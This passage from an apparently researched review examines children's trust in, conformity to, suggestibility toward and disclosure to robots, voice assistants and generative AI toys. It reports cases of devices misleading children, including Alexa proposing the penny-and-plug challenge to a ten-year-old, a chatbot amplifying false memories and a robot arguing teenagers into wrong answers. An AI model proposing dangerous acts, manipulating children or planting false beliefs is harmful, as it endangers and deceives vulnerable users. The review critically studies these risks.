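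Geng and colleagues' results fit this account. Their preschoolers judged devices by past accuracy but tended to trust people even when those people had been wrong. The Concordia experiment put the two cues, accuracy and being human, in conflict. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* describes how children watched a video of Nao, a competent robot, sitting beside a woman who got things wrong. Five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, while three-year-olds had no preference.

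Two further studies used informants that didn't speak. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found that three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent person. Five-year-olds sided with whichever was accurate, even when the robot gave little sign of acting on its own.

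Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) found a different pattern in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* In their study, 111 children aged 3 to 6 watched videos at home of a robot and a human naming objects. If only one of them had been reliable, the children mostly believed that one. If both had been reliable, they leaned towards the robot. Dolan (2024) adds in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that the younger children favoured the robot more strongly, while older ones increasingly favoured the human. In the other experiments, the youngest children were the ones who gave people the benefit of the doubt.

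Part of the difference may come from what the children had to decide. When both informants had been right, children lost nothing by choosing the robot, which was more exciting than a grown-up. They also preferred the robot socially, regardless of its record, so some of their answers in the naming game could reflect liking. The children in Li and Yow's study never had to choose between a robot and a person, so a preference for robots was less likely to affect their answers. But this doesn't explain why three-year-olds in the Concordia experiment did not prefer a robot that was both novel and correct. Repeating the two-informant game after children had spent a few weeks with the robot would show how much of its advantage came from novelty.

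Stower and colleagues also asked children whether the human or the robot did things on purpose. Children tended to choose the human when the human had been unreliable, but they didn't tend to choose the robot when it had been unreliable. A person who calls a cup a ball is probably joking or lying, but a robot may just have made a mistake.

### One mistake, then another

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tracked children's trust from one answer to the next. Over Zoom, 168 children aged 4 to 7 played a word game with either the robot Nao or a young woman, shown on video. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object. The child then chose a name, and a bell or buzzer showed whether the choice was right.

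The partner gave the right name in the first four rounds and the wrong one in the last four. After each wrong name, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some said this and apologised, and some said "ha ha I told you the wrong one."

| Round | Partner's record so far | Children who chose the partner's name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | About 61% |
| 6 | Four right, one wrong | 57–68% |
| 7 | Four right, two wrong | 25–43%; 7% for the woman who misled them on purpose |
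| 8 | Four right, three wrong | 18–25%; 11% for the woman who misled them on purpose |

The ranges cover groups of 28 children, and chance is 33 percent. In the first round, children knew nothing about their partner but still followed it nearly twice as often as chance, whether it was a robot or a woman. One mistake had little effect on how often they followed it. After two, most groups were back at chance, which suggests that children no longer gave the partner's answer extra weight. Only children tricked by the woman followed their partner clearly less often than chance.

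This pattern is fairly sensible, since a partner who has been right four times out of five is still worth listening to. The children also had unusually good information, because a buzzer signaled every mistake within seconds, which no toy does.

Older children followed the partner less throughout the game. Even while the partner was accurate, the odds of choosing its answer fell by about a quarter with each extra year of age. Older children also trusted it less than the 168 adults who played. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that six- and seven-year-olds, who are learning to read and being graded on it, take a word game more seriously than preschoolers do.

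In one exception, children aged six and seven were more likely to keep following a robot that apologised than a woman who apologised. The researchers suggest that children know people apologise out of habit, so an apology from a machine may seem more sincere. The odds of continuing to follow were about three times as high for the robot, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to odds ten times as high. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not specified it before collecting the data.

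If the effect is real, it is a problem for toys. The robot kept giving wrong answers after each apology, so the children who stayed with it trusted it more than its accuracy justified. Chatbots apologise readily and can repeat the mistake in the next sentence.

Flanagan and colleagues found no sign that children trusted Nao more if they thought it could think or tell good from bad. Children did trust it more if they thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions. The studies tested children of different ages with different games, so this doesn't overturn Brink and Wellman's result with three-year-olds. It does suggest that by school age, believing a robot knows a lot may affect children's trust more than believing it has a mind, and toy companies can encourage the first belief with claims on the box.

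Nearly all of these experiments used video. In *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues instead had preschool and school-age children play in person with a human or a humanoid robot, and studied how the children gained, lost and regained trust in their partner. They too generally found no substantial difference in how much children trusted the human and the robot. This makes it less likely that the similar results for Nao and the woman came only from seeing both on a screen.

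### What a machine ought to know

Made-up names are useful in experiments because no child already knows them. But with real questions, which source is reliable depends on the question. A voice assistant may be a good source for the height of a mountain but a poor one for the favourite food of someone in the room.

In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) had 80 children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 listen to an unfamiliar voice assistant and a person introduced as the experimenter's friend answer several kinds of question. Compared with the younger children, the older ones trusted the voice assistant more for facts and the friend more for personal information about the experimenter. In a second study, another 80 children showed the same pattern when they chose which informant to ask.

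The younger children were worse at choosing the right informant for each question. Girouard and Danovitch reported in their 2021 summary of the research that the younger children were the ones who trusted the voice assistant on personal information about the researcher. *Phone a Friend or Ask Alexa?*, an early report from the same group (Streble, Gregg and colleagues, 2020), found that younger children showed no preference between the informants for stable facts but were more likely to believe personal facts from the device. A four-year-old might therefore believe a toy that tells her when her mother will be home, or what her friend thinks of her. Generative toys do make mistakes about people, as when Grem called Ivy by another girl's name.

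Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between this age trend and the findings of Flanagan and colleagues, whose older children were more sceptical. The children in Flanagan's study had no reason to think that Nao knew the names of strange objects, and the partner was then wrong four times in a row. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch asked about things that a voice assistant might well be expected to know. Older children seem to need more reason to believe a device, and they have one when the question is an ordinary factual one.

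That is mostly good judgement, but it leaves older children vulnerable when a device gets a fact wrong. In the 2022 study, the children's trust didn't depend on whether they had a voice assistant at home or on how much they thought each informant could know. Children who accepted an informant's statement were also more likely to remember it later.

### A toy that is wrong one time in twenty

The inaccurate robots in these experiments are easy to spot because they call a ball a book, get every familiar object wrong, or make four mistakes in a row. A generative toy is more likely to give mostly correct answers and an occasional false one, all in the same cheerful voice.

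Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of a toy's answers are wrong and that the mistakes fall at random. A child asks four questions to which she already knows the answers, much as the experimenters do with hairbrushes and teddy bears. Each answer has a 95 percent chance of being right, so even a child who carefully monitors accuracy has about an 81 percent chance (0.95 to the fourth power) of seeing no mistakes.

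| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that 4 checkable answers are all right | Chance that 20 checkable answers are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 36% |
| 20% | 41% | 1% |
| 100%, as with many experimental informants | 0% | 0% |

After hearing four correct answers, a child can hardly tell whether a toy errs 1 percent of the time or 5 percent. She would need to hear many more answers, and she would have to recognise and remember the mistakes.

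A child also can't check most of the answers that matter. She asks about sharks because she doesn't know about them. If she asks the toy 20 questions and already knows four of the answers, she has a 19 percent chance of hearing a mistake she can recognise and a 56 percent chance of hearing at least one she can't. This probably understates the problem, because language models tend to be less reliable on obscure facts than on common ones. Good answers about cats and dogs are therefore a poor guide to answers about deep-sea fish.

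Most of the children in Flanagan and colleagues' game kept following their partner after one mistake. With a toy that is right 95 percent of the time, they would usually be correct to do so. A child who rejected everything the toy said would reject 19 true answers for every false one. Children need some sign of which answers to doubt.

People give such signs by admitting what they don't know. Flanagan and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers kept trusting a person who admitted ignorance about some things and was confident about others. A toy could do something similar if it said "I'm not sure" when it was more likely to be wrong. If it says this at random, or never, the child can't use its tone to judge whether an answer is right.

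### Do children overtrust generative AI?

Overtrust means relying on a device more than is justified by its accuracy or the interests it serves. To show overtrust, researchers need to measure both how much children rely on the device and how often it is right. Recent studies of generative AI often report overtrust, but few measure both.

The most direct observations come from older children. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, worked with 26 middle-school-age girls, who at first overtrusted ChatGPT. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), which uses puzzles to help children find errors in an AI's reasoning, describes earlier research in which children accepted ChatGPT's incorrect solution to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. The same research found that children were more likely to overtrust AI on unfamiliar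 subjects, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the shark questions.

*If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (2025), a study of children's hopes and fears about generative AI, likewise warns that children overestimate these systems and may miss errors in a coherent answer. It bases this warning partly on work by Solyst and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

In the naming game, Nao gave only an answer, right or wrong. In the multiplication example, ChatGPT also gives reasons, and plausible reasons can make a false answer more convincing. A child who can follow each line may take that as proof that the result is right. Older children could be more vulnerable in this respect, since a four-year-old can't follow long multiplication and so won't be persuaded by it.

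How certain the machine sounds also matters. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which learners who used generative chatbots often missed errors, but adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. This agrees with the older findings about people who admit ignorance.

Ozturk and colleagues had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots and set how confident they should sound, from hedging at the lowest level to asserting the answer outright at the highest. Those aged 10 to 13 chose higher confidence than those aged 14 to 18. However, the comparison included only 24 younger and 15 older students, and those who chose a confident voice did not necessarily believe everything the chatbot said.

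Some students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the students had built them to do. This is a reasonable use of the word, so a child who is asked whether they "trust" an AI might say yes and mean only that it works as intended.

In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) are trying to improve such questions. They began with a sample of 289 children and tested the structure of their questionnaire on 85 of them. They point out that validated measures of children's trust in AI are scarce, and that children can also trust too little, giving up on a useful tool after a single mistake. Flanagan and colleagues' younger players were more forgiving, though they were in the middle of a game and could not easily leave it. A questionnaire can record how reliable an AI seems to a child,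 but researchers would still have to check the AI's answers to find out whether she trusts it too much.

There is reasonable evidence that some schoolchildren overtrust generative AI, especially on subjects they don't know, but almost no evidence about how common this is. The best recent evidence on preschoolers is Geng and colleagues' experiment, which supports the older finding that children this age can track a device's accuracy. But its informants were consistently accurate or inaccurate, so it didn't test whether children notice an occasional mistake in a free conversation.

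Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025), in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, planned an experiment in which 216 children aged seven and up would judge answers to health-related science questions from a human or a chatbot. To study younger children, researchers could adapt the ToyTalk mode that plants false facts in some replies. They could make 5 percent of the answers false for one group of four-year-olds and 20 percent for another, then test whether the second group came to believe the toy less.

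## How devices change children's answers and actions

A child can follow a device without believing it. She may repeat an answer she knows is wrong because everyone else at the table gave it, or try something a smart speaker proposed because it sounded fun. Devices can influence children in at least four ways. A child may copy a group's answer, remember something a device suggested as part of an event, accept a device's judgment about what is okay, or do what it proposes. A device that influences children in one of these ways may not influence them in another, so researchers have had to test each way separately.

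### Three robots and a line

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published what became the standard test of conformity, which means changing one's answer or behaviour to match other people's. A participant says which of three lines is the same length as a fourth. The answer is obvious, but everyone else in the room secretly works for the experimenter, and in some rounds they all give the same wrong answer before the participant speaks. Asch's college students agreed with the group in 32 percent of those rounds, although a quarter of the students never did.

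In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues replaced the accomplices with three small Nao robots. They tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, England. Twenty-one children did the task alone, and 22 answered aloud after the robots. The robots were scripted to all give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds and the right answer in the other six. Sometimes a robot turned to look at the child after answering.

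Children working alone got 87 percent of answers right and those with the robots got 75 percent, according to the University of Plymouth. When the robots were wrong, 74 percent of the children's errors matched the robots' answer.

Children may have scored lower because three talking robots distracted them, rather than because they copied the robots. If distracted children chose between the two wrong lines at random, about half of their errors would match the robots' answer, so 74 percent suggests copying. But one wrong line may have been more tempting than the other, so a better baseline would be how often children working alone chose the same wrong line. Vollmer and colleagues add that children did no worse than usual in the six rounds when the robots were right, which is also evidence against distraction.

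The effect was modest, and most answers were still correct. If the university's percentages apply to the 12 misleading rounds, children made between one and two errors on average when working alone and three with the robots, about two of which matched the robots' answers.

In the same experiment, 60 adults aged 18 to 69 worked alone, with three people or with three robots. The people lowered the adults' scores, but the robots had no detectable effect. Adults may not resist robots in general, though. The Next Web (2018) objected that Nao looks and sounds like a child, so the adults may have ignored it as they would a child. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) lists two other experiments with groups of robots in which people conformed and two in which they didn't.

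Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human classmates, because it is hard to train children as convincing accomplices. So their experiment can't show whether robots exert more or less pressure than other children do. Classmates do exert a lot of pressure. In an experiment cited in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 85 percent of children aged 3 to 5 and 42 percent of those aged 6 to 8 deferred to three classmates in Asch's test.

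It also matters whether the children changed their minds or only their answers. Haun and Tomasello, in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, found that four-year-olds often repeated the obvious mistake of three other children but did not change their real judgement. In another experiment, children named the line that a group of adults had chosen, but relied on what they saw when they had to pick the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. Vollmer's children answered only in public, with the robots and an adult listening, so they may have known the right answer even when they gave the wrong one.

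### One toy instead of three robots

A child at home usually has one talking toy, not three that agree with each other. Asch's follow-up experiments suggest that this should considerably weaken the pressure to conform. Conformity rose with group size, up to about four people, and fell sharply if even one member gave a different answer. A brother who disagrees with the toy could have the same effect at home. In many conversations, no brother is there to disagree, but there is also no group backing up the toy's answer.

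A single device can still influence a child who doesn't know the answer. The children in Flanagan and colleagues' word game often followed a robot they knew nothing about. They were using it as a source of information, whereas Asch's test measures whether people will contradict what they can plainly see.

A device can also argue for a wrong answer. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, had 22 Swedish students, aged about 16 and a half on average, solve a geometry problem with a Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask. An experimenter in the room secretly chose the robot's lines from a prepared set. The students thought the experimenter was there only to watch for technical problems and hand out a questionnaire. They had recently studied the material, and all of them produced evidence for the correct answer, that one angle was twice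 as large as another, but the robot said it was four times as large.

Three students agreed with the robot at once. The other 19 objected, and the robot then offered up to six arguments, some very weak, such as that the angle looked four times as large. Eleven of those students changed their minds, and eight did not. In total, the polite robot got 14 of 22 teenagers to accept a wrong answer to a problem they had been solving correctly, in a session of no more than 11 minutes.

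It isn't clear how much of this came from the arguments. The study had no comparison group in which the robot only repeated itself, or one in which a person argued the same case. The robot ended the debate by asking whose answer they should choose, and some students may have given in just to finish. The students also came from one class, and 19 of the 22 were male. Still, most of those who gave way did so only after the robot persisted, and a language model can produce new arguments for as long as a child keeps talking. A four-year-old might not follow the arguments, but she could still give in because she was tired of disagreeing.

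González-Oliveras and colleagues chose not to have the robot say things like "All other students have agreed to this solution". A generative toy could make up such a group. A company could also have two toys agree with each other in front of a child. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did.

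Nobody seems to have repeated Asch's conformity test with children and robots that run on a language model. A toy at home probably exerts less group pressure than the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop did, but it has more time with the child and can tailor what it says to them.

### Questions that change a memory

Suggestibility is the tendency to take a questioner's suggestion into one's own report or memory. If a toy asks a child what colour the clown's hat was at a party that had no clown, she may later remember a clown, especially if she is young enough to have trouble recalling when she learned something.

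The early evidence on robots was reassuring. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013) showed 101 participants slides of a man stealing money and a calculator from a drawer while pretending to fix a chair (Mississippi State University, *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, 2013). Either a person or a Nao robot controlled by a hidden operator then interviewed the participants, and some questions mentioned objects that had not been in the slides.

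When a person asked questions containing false information, participants' recall was 40 percent less accurate than that of people who had heard none. When a Nao robot asked the same questions, the researchers detected no effect. Bethel said the scripts were identical and that her team had told the human interviewers "to be as robotic as possible."

*Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (Buchanan, 2017) reports the same outcome in a similar experiment with children. False information impaired the children's memory when it came from a person but not when it came from a robot. This happened even though the interviewers used a protocol designed to get accurate accounts from child witnesses.

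Buchanan analysed the interviews to find out why. The human interviewers asked more questions than the robot, affirmed the children's answers more often and gave more nonverbal encouragement. They also let slip things they already knew about the event, which the protocol forbids. The robot was less able to respond spontaneously, and Buchanan thinks this spared the children the social pressure that comes with a human interviewer. If so, the robot was safe partly because its conversation was limited, and toy companies are working hard to make their toys better at conversation.

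Later studies fit this worry. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* reports two experiments, with a total of 120 participants, in which a social robot occasionally gave people false information before a memory test. People picked up false memories from it, so even a scripted robot isn't always harmless.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared ways of asking adults misleading questions about something they had witnessed. A generative chatbot misled them in 36.4 percent of responses, a scripted chatbot in 26.8 percent and a written survey in 21.6 percent. A week later, the generative chatbot's figure was almost unchanged at 36.8 percent. One likely reason the generative chatbot misled adults more often is that it could respond to each answer immediately and reinforce mistakes. In Buchanan's study, the human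 interviewers also affirmed answers more than the robot did.

A language model doesn't have to mislead children, however. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, showed a filmed event to 78 children aged 6 to 8 and asked them questions written either by ChatGPT or by people with no interview training. ChatGPT's questions drew out less false information overall, but there were fewer of them, and the amount of false information per question was about the same for both.

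These results are compatible with the ones from adults. The chatbot in the false-memory experiment asked misleading questions by design, while the researchers in the children's study wanted ChatGPT to follow good interviewing practice. A human also read ChatGPT's questions aloud, so the study tested their wording, not the effect of talking to a machine. A toy instructed to keep a conversation lively could behave more like either one. The missing experiment would have a generative toy chat with children about something they had seen and get one detail wrong, then test the children's memory a week later.

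### A doll that says it's okay

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll that looked and sounded like a toddler. *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the doll could change what children aged 4 to 10 thought was okay, and whether it could get them to break an instruction. The researchers controlled what Cayla said and did not tell the children until afterwards.

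Forty children watched five short videos on a tablet and answered whether the behaviour in each was "OK or not OK". Two questions were moral ones, about teasing and hitting another child. The other three were about social conventions: taking out a toy at snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare. Twelve of the children then played tic-tac-toe with Cayla and 14 played with an adult. When these children answered the questions again, their partner said each time that the behaviour was OK, but didn't argue if the child disagreed. The other 14 children answered twice without a partner.

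The researchers counted changes from "not OK" to "OK" and compared each partner's group with the children who had no partner. The table gives the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the partner had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05.

| Questions | Adult compared with no partner | Doll compared with no partner |
|---|---|---|
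| All five | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| Moral | 0.208 | 0.033 |
| Social conventions | 0.012 | 0.142 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that the doll influenced children's moral judgements but not their judgements about conventions. This is surprising because children usually yield more easily on conventions, as they did with the adult. The result is also fragile, because with six comparisons, one is fairly likely to fall below 0.05 by chance, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons would leave only the adult's overall effect significant. The median number of changed moral answers was zero, so the result apparently came from a minority of the 12 children in the group. The children with Cayla also changed both kinds of answer about equally often, so the doll did not clearly affect moral judgements more than judgements about conventions.

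Some of the children may not have changed their minds. After the Cayla doll approved of teasing, one child, whom the researchers call Jamie, stared at it and answered "not OK". When Cayla approved of the next behavior too, Jamie looked at the doll again and answered "OK" to that question and the next two. The researchers suggest that children like Jamie may have been testing the doll.

Researchers also tested whether 31 of the children would break an instruction. A researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, asked the child not to look inside, and left for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the child's partner, either Cayla or an adult, encouraged the child to look, beginning with "There is a surprise in the box!" and ending with a direct suggestion to open it. Eight of the 31 children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. Children with Cayla waited an average of 4 minutes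 58 seconds, about the same as children who were alone, who waited 4 minutes 53 seconds. Those with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds.

Only eight children took this test with Cayla. Even if none of them had opened the box, the toy could still be one that persuades up to three children in ten. Some of the children who refused treated the doll as a younger child who didn't know the rules. A boy the researchers call Casey said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," and moved the box further away. A toy that sounds like an adult, or whose maker presents it as a tutor, might not get that reaction. Williams and colleagues also expect a toy to become more persuasive as children spend more time with it, though they didn't test this.

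What children said about Cayla didn't predict what they did. A boy the researchers call Avery never accepted its answers and often scolded it, yet he later reported that it always told the truth. If the researchers had only interviewed him about trust, they could easily have put him in the wrong group.

### A penny and a phone charger

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked her family's Amazon Echo speaker for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause a violent electric shock or a fire. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* reports that Alexa said it had found the challenge on the web. The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and stopped her from trying it.

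The web page warned people about the challenge and added, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!", but Alexa left that line out. According to Her.ie (2021), the software had apparently picked the page because it contained the word "challenge". Narcity's *Alexa Challenged A Girl To Touch A Live Plug With A Penny* reports that Amazon called the reply an error and said it had acted quickly to fix it.

If Alexa had told the girl that sharks are mammals, a teacher could have corrected her before the mistake did any harm, even years later. But a child can act on a suggestion within seconds. The penny reply also accurately described a real challenge, so a filter that checked only for accuracy would have let it through. Keeping track of Alexa's past mistakes wouldn't have helped much either, because the girl had asked for an activity rather than information.

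Children's refusal to open Cayla's box is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse a request like this one. Casey knew the rule because an adult had just told him, and the doll was urging him to break it. Nobody had told Livdahl's daughter that day not to put a penny on a plug, and a challenge is supposed to be a bit daring.

The case shows that a device can propose something dangerous, but not how often children would go along with it, and researchers can't test that with a wall outlet. One substitute is a computer game in which players earn points for each pump of a balloon that may burst at any moment. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* describes separate research that used the game to study whether a robot could nudge undergraduates to take more risks. A version for younger children could have a toy say "one more!" to some and stay quiet with others.

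### Setting an example and making a sale

A device's own actions can also influence what children do. In *Who will you imitate?*, Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025) had 72 Italian children aged 9 to 14 play a miming game in groups of four, led by a Nao robot standing on the teacher's desk. The robot mimed two of the actions oddly. For example, to cheer, it slowly raised one arm and said "hurray" in a flat voice.

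Children mimed these two actions in an odd way 21.5 percent of the time before they saw the robot's versions and 43.8 percent of the time afterwards. The robot evidently had some influence, but children ignored its example more often than not. In groups where one child usually moved first, the others copied the robot about 71 percent of the time when that child did, and 25 percent of the time when that child didn't. It looks as though children were watching each other more than the robot, though friends may also like the same gestures. At home, an older sister who does what the toy suggests might be more persuasive than the toy.

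The same team had earlier run a strategy game in which a robot gave good and bad advice to children of about the same age. The children rarely changed their plans because of the advice, especially after the robot had made mistakes. At least in the miming study, the children had taken lessons in programming Nao, so the robot probably impressed them less than it once had.

A robot could also set a good example. Williams and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which robots encouraged curiosity and the belief that ability grows with effort. *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021) describes an experiment on generosity in which a robot gave away stickers. The researchers measured whether children then gave away any of their own stickers and how many, and had them make the choice more than once. Repeating the choice is a useful check, since a child may give once only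 because she has guessed what the adults want.

Robots could use the same influence to sell things to children. Vollmer and colleagues asked whether children would comply more with a robot's product recommendations than with ordinary advertising, but their experiment didn't test this. There is reason to expect a recommendation to sway children more than a wrong answer about a line. Asch found that people conformed more when the right answer was less clear, and a child choosing her favorite cartoon or cereal has no right answer to give up when she agrees with her toy.

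A toy that promotes products can also use methods that González-Oliveras and colleagues excluded from their experiment. They gave their robot a neutral voice and restrained expressions so that students wouldn't be swayed by liking it, and they didn't let it appeal to favours it had done. Makers of AI toys want children to like the toys, and some advertise the toy as a best friend. A friend's recommendation doesn't sound like an advertisement, particularly to a child who doesn't know that a company writes the toy's instructions.

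When a toy offers a child a subscription, like the paid memory plan in Dangol and colleagues' comic strip, she usually needs someone else's card to buy it. This gives parents an advantage they don't have when a device suggests something she can do without permission, such as touching a penny to a plug.

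## What children tell a device, and who else hears it

Unlike an ordinary teddy bear, a generative AI toy usually sends what a child says to a company's servers. If she tells it that she wet the bed, a copy of her words may stay there for her parents, the company's staff or a stranger to read.

Psychologists use "disclosure" to mean telling a listener personal information. Several researchers who have studied children's disclosure to robots hoped that a robot could help children talk about things they find hard to tell an adult.

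### Three kinds of secret

Secrets between a child and a device can take three forms. The child may confide something of her own, such as a fear of the dark. She may reveal something another person asked her to keep quiet, such as a birthday present or abuse by an uncle. Or the device may ask her to hide something from adults, which some new laws forbid.

Much of the evidence on whether children would tell a robot their own secrets comes from asking them. Fior and colleagues (2010) had 184 children aged 5 to 16 interact with a small robot arm and then fill in a questionnaire. *Robot-Mediated Interviews* (Wood, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2013) reports that 85.9 percent of them thought the robot could be their friend, 67.4 percent would talk to it, and 45.7 percent would share a secret with it. In *Physical extracurricular activities in educational child-robot interaction* (2016), 58.3 percent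 of children in one group and 54.5 percent in another said they would tell a robot a secret. Those percentages are consistent with 7 of 12 children and 6 of 11.

These are stated intentions, which may not match what children do. A child may say yes without having a particular secret in mind, or say no and still blurt something out later.

Children report telling much less to a device they already use. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a Scottish study of smart speakers, 82 percent of 166 children aged 8 to 11 said they didn't tell their speaker secrets. Some of the 28 children interviewed, who were mostly aged 6 to 11, thought the speaker might spread what they told it. A group of older children saw no point in telling it secrets. One boy said parents would probably do something about a problem, whereas Alexa would only play adverts for "anti-crying material". A toy that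 answers with sympathy and a follow-up question takes away that reason for keeping quiet, so children may tell generative toys more than the Scottish study suggests.

The closest experiment on a device that asks for secrecy involved adults. In *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015), 81 adults took a 20-minute laboratory tour. The guide was a person, a sociable version of the robot Robovie, or a Robovie with more basic social behaviour. During the tour, the guide told them about a personal failing and asked them to keep it secret. The experimenter later asked about it directly, with the guide still in the room. Sixty-seven percent kept the person's secret and 59 percent kept the sociable robot's, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 11 percent kept the more basic robot's secret.

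Children might well do the same. Many of the 9- to 15-year-olds who let Robovie's mistake about their shoes pass did so out of politeness or awkwardness. But a robot's embarrassing failing is a mild secret, and a request to hide something from one's mother is more serious. Researchers could test this safely by having a toy ask children not to mention that it had skipped a page of a story.

### Passing on somebody else's secret

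Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati (2011) tested whether 41 preschoolers, aged four and five according to Wood and colleagues, would reveal a secret to an adult or a robot. The lead investigator told each child a secret and asked them not to tell anyone. The child then played follow-the-leader with an adult and, separately, with a Nao robot. During a break in each game, the child was asked five questions that nudged them to reveal the secret.

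The children seemed about as likely to tell the secret to the robot as to the adult, and needed a similar amount of prompting. They also greeted the robot and took turns with it much as they did with the adult. But Wood and colleagues describe the numerical results as inconclusive, so they don't show that the robot and the adult were equally good at getting the secret. A study of 41 children can easily miss a moderate difference. Each child also met both partners, and a child who has already told one may find it easier to tell the other.

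The secret was harmless, and the child had heard it only minutes earlier from someone she barely knew. A child whose uncle has threatened her has far stronger reasons to keep quiet. Still, the experiment suggests that preschoolers treat a robot's questions much like an adult's, so a robot might help a frightened child to speak. A toy that asks friendly questions about home might also collect information the family never meant to share.

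### Interviews with a robot

Wood and colleagues interviewed 21 children aged 7 to 9 at an English primary school to find out whether children would take a robot interviewer seriously. Each child had two interviews a week apart, one with a man and one with KASPAR, a child-sized robot with a simplified face. The same man ran KASPAR's interviews, hiding in a small tent and pressing keys to play the robot's lines.

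The interviews followed British police guidance for child witnesses, in which the interviewer starts with neutral chat and then asks for a free account before any specific questions. The interviews were about a talent show that had just taken place at the school.

Children said an average of 359 words to the robot and 373 to the man, and gave about the same number of names and other details. With so few children, the data are compatible with anything from about 90 fewer words to the robot to about 60 more. KASPAR took much longer to reply, a total of 74 seconds per interview compared with the man's 20, but the children evidently put up with it. The study shows that children will talk to a robot, but it doesn't show that they will confide in one, because nobody had any reason to hide who won a talent show.

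In a later study, *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (Abbasi et al., 2022), a Nao robot spent 45 minutes with each of 28 children aged 8 to 13 and asked them about sadness and worry using two standard questionnaires. One has 13 items about low mood over the past two weeks (*Robotising Psychometrics*, 2024). The other is longer and covers anxiety and depression. The children had already answered the longer one online, and their parents had answered it about them.

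Abbasi and colleagues divided the children into three groups by their scores on the mood questionnaire. Those who seemed to be doing well gave the robot more positive answers than they had given online, and those who seemed to be doing worst gave it more negative ones. The researchers concluded that the robot was the best of the three methods at identifying possible problems. One of them told Collins, who covered the study for the University of Cambridge, that robots could help children "share things they might not be comfortable sharing at first".

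The difference between the children's answers to the robot and their online answers may partly reflect their mood on the day, because the robot also asked the mood questions that the researchers used to sort them. A child who felt gloomy that day would tend to give gloomy answers to both of the robot's questionnaires, which would help put her in the worst-off group. She answered online on a different day, so those answers would probably look more cheerful even if she had been equally frank both times. The study also had no human interviewer, so it can't separate the effect of a robot from the effect of saying the answers aloud.

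In the group's follow-up, *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024), a robot talked to children online over several sessions but did not build on what they had said before. A generative toy with stored memory can do this, which may make it better at listening to children, but it also stores more of what they say.

None of these robots composed its own questions. There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether children tell a generative toy more than they would tell a person, so these studies are only a starting point.

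### How a robot gets a child to say more

People usually get to know each other by trading information, starting with things like favourite foods and moving on to more personal matters. In reciprocal disclosure, one person reveals something and the other tends to feel she should offer something similar. A robot can start the exchange too, although whatever it reveals about its life is made up.

In *Getting acquainted*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) used this method to prepare a Nao robot to distract children in cancer treatment during stressful procedures. They tested it with healthy schoolchildren. If a child said that her favourite pet was a dog, the robot might ask why and then tell her about Buddy, a dog it said it knew, who had jumped into a river to get his ball back.

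In the first study, a hidden operator controlled the robot while 30 children aged 8 to 10 told it about their favourite things. With half of the children, the robot always said it had the same favourites. With the others, it agreed less emphatically, and one time in five it preferred something else. Children typically made 13 statements about themselves to the robot that always agreed and 10 to the other version. They also felt more similar to the robot that always agreed, and found it no less authentic. Both versions told stories about themselves, so the experiment shows the effect of agreement. Language models also tend to agree with people.

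In the second study, 75 children aged 8 to 11 talked to an autonomous robot. Children who gave more personal answers tended to like the robot more (a correlation of 0.34) and to feel better afterwards (0.26). The amount they told it wasn't reliably related to how much they liked it or to whether their mood improved.

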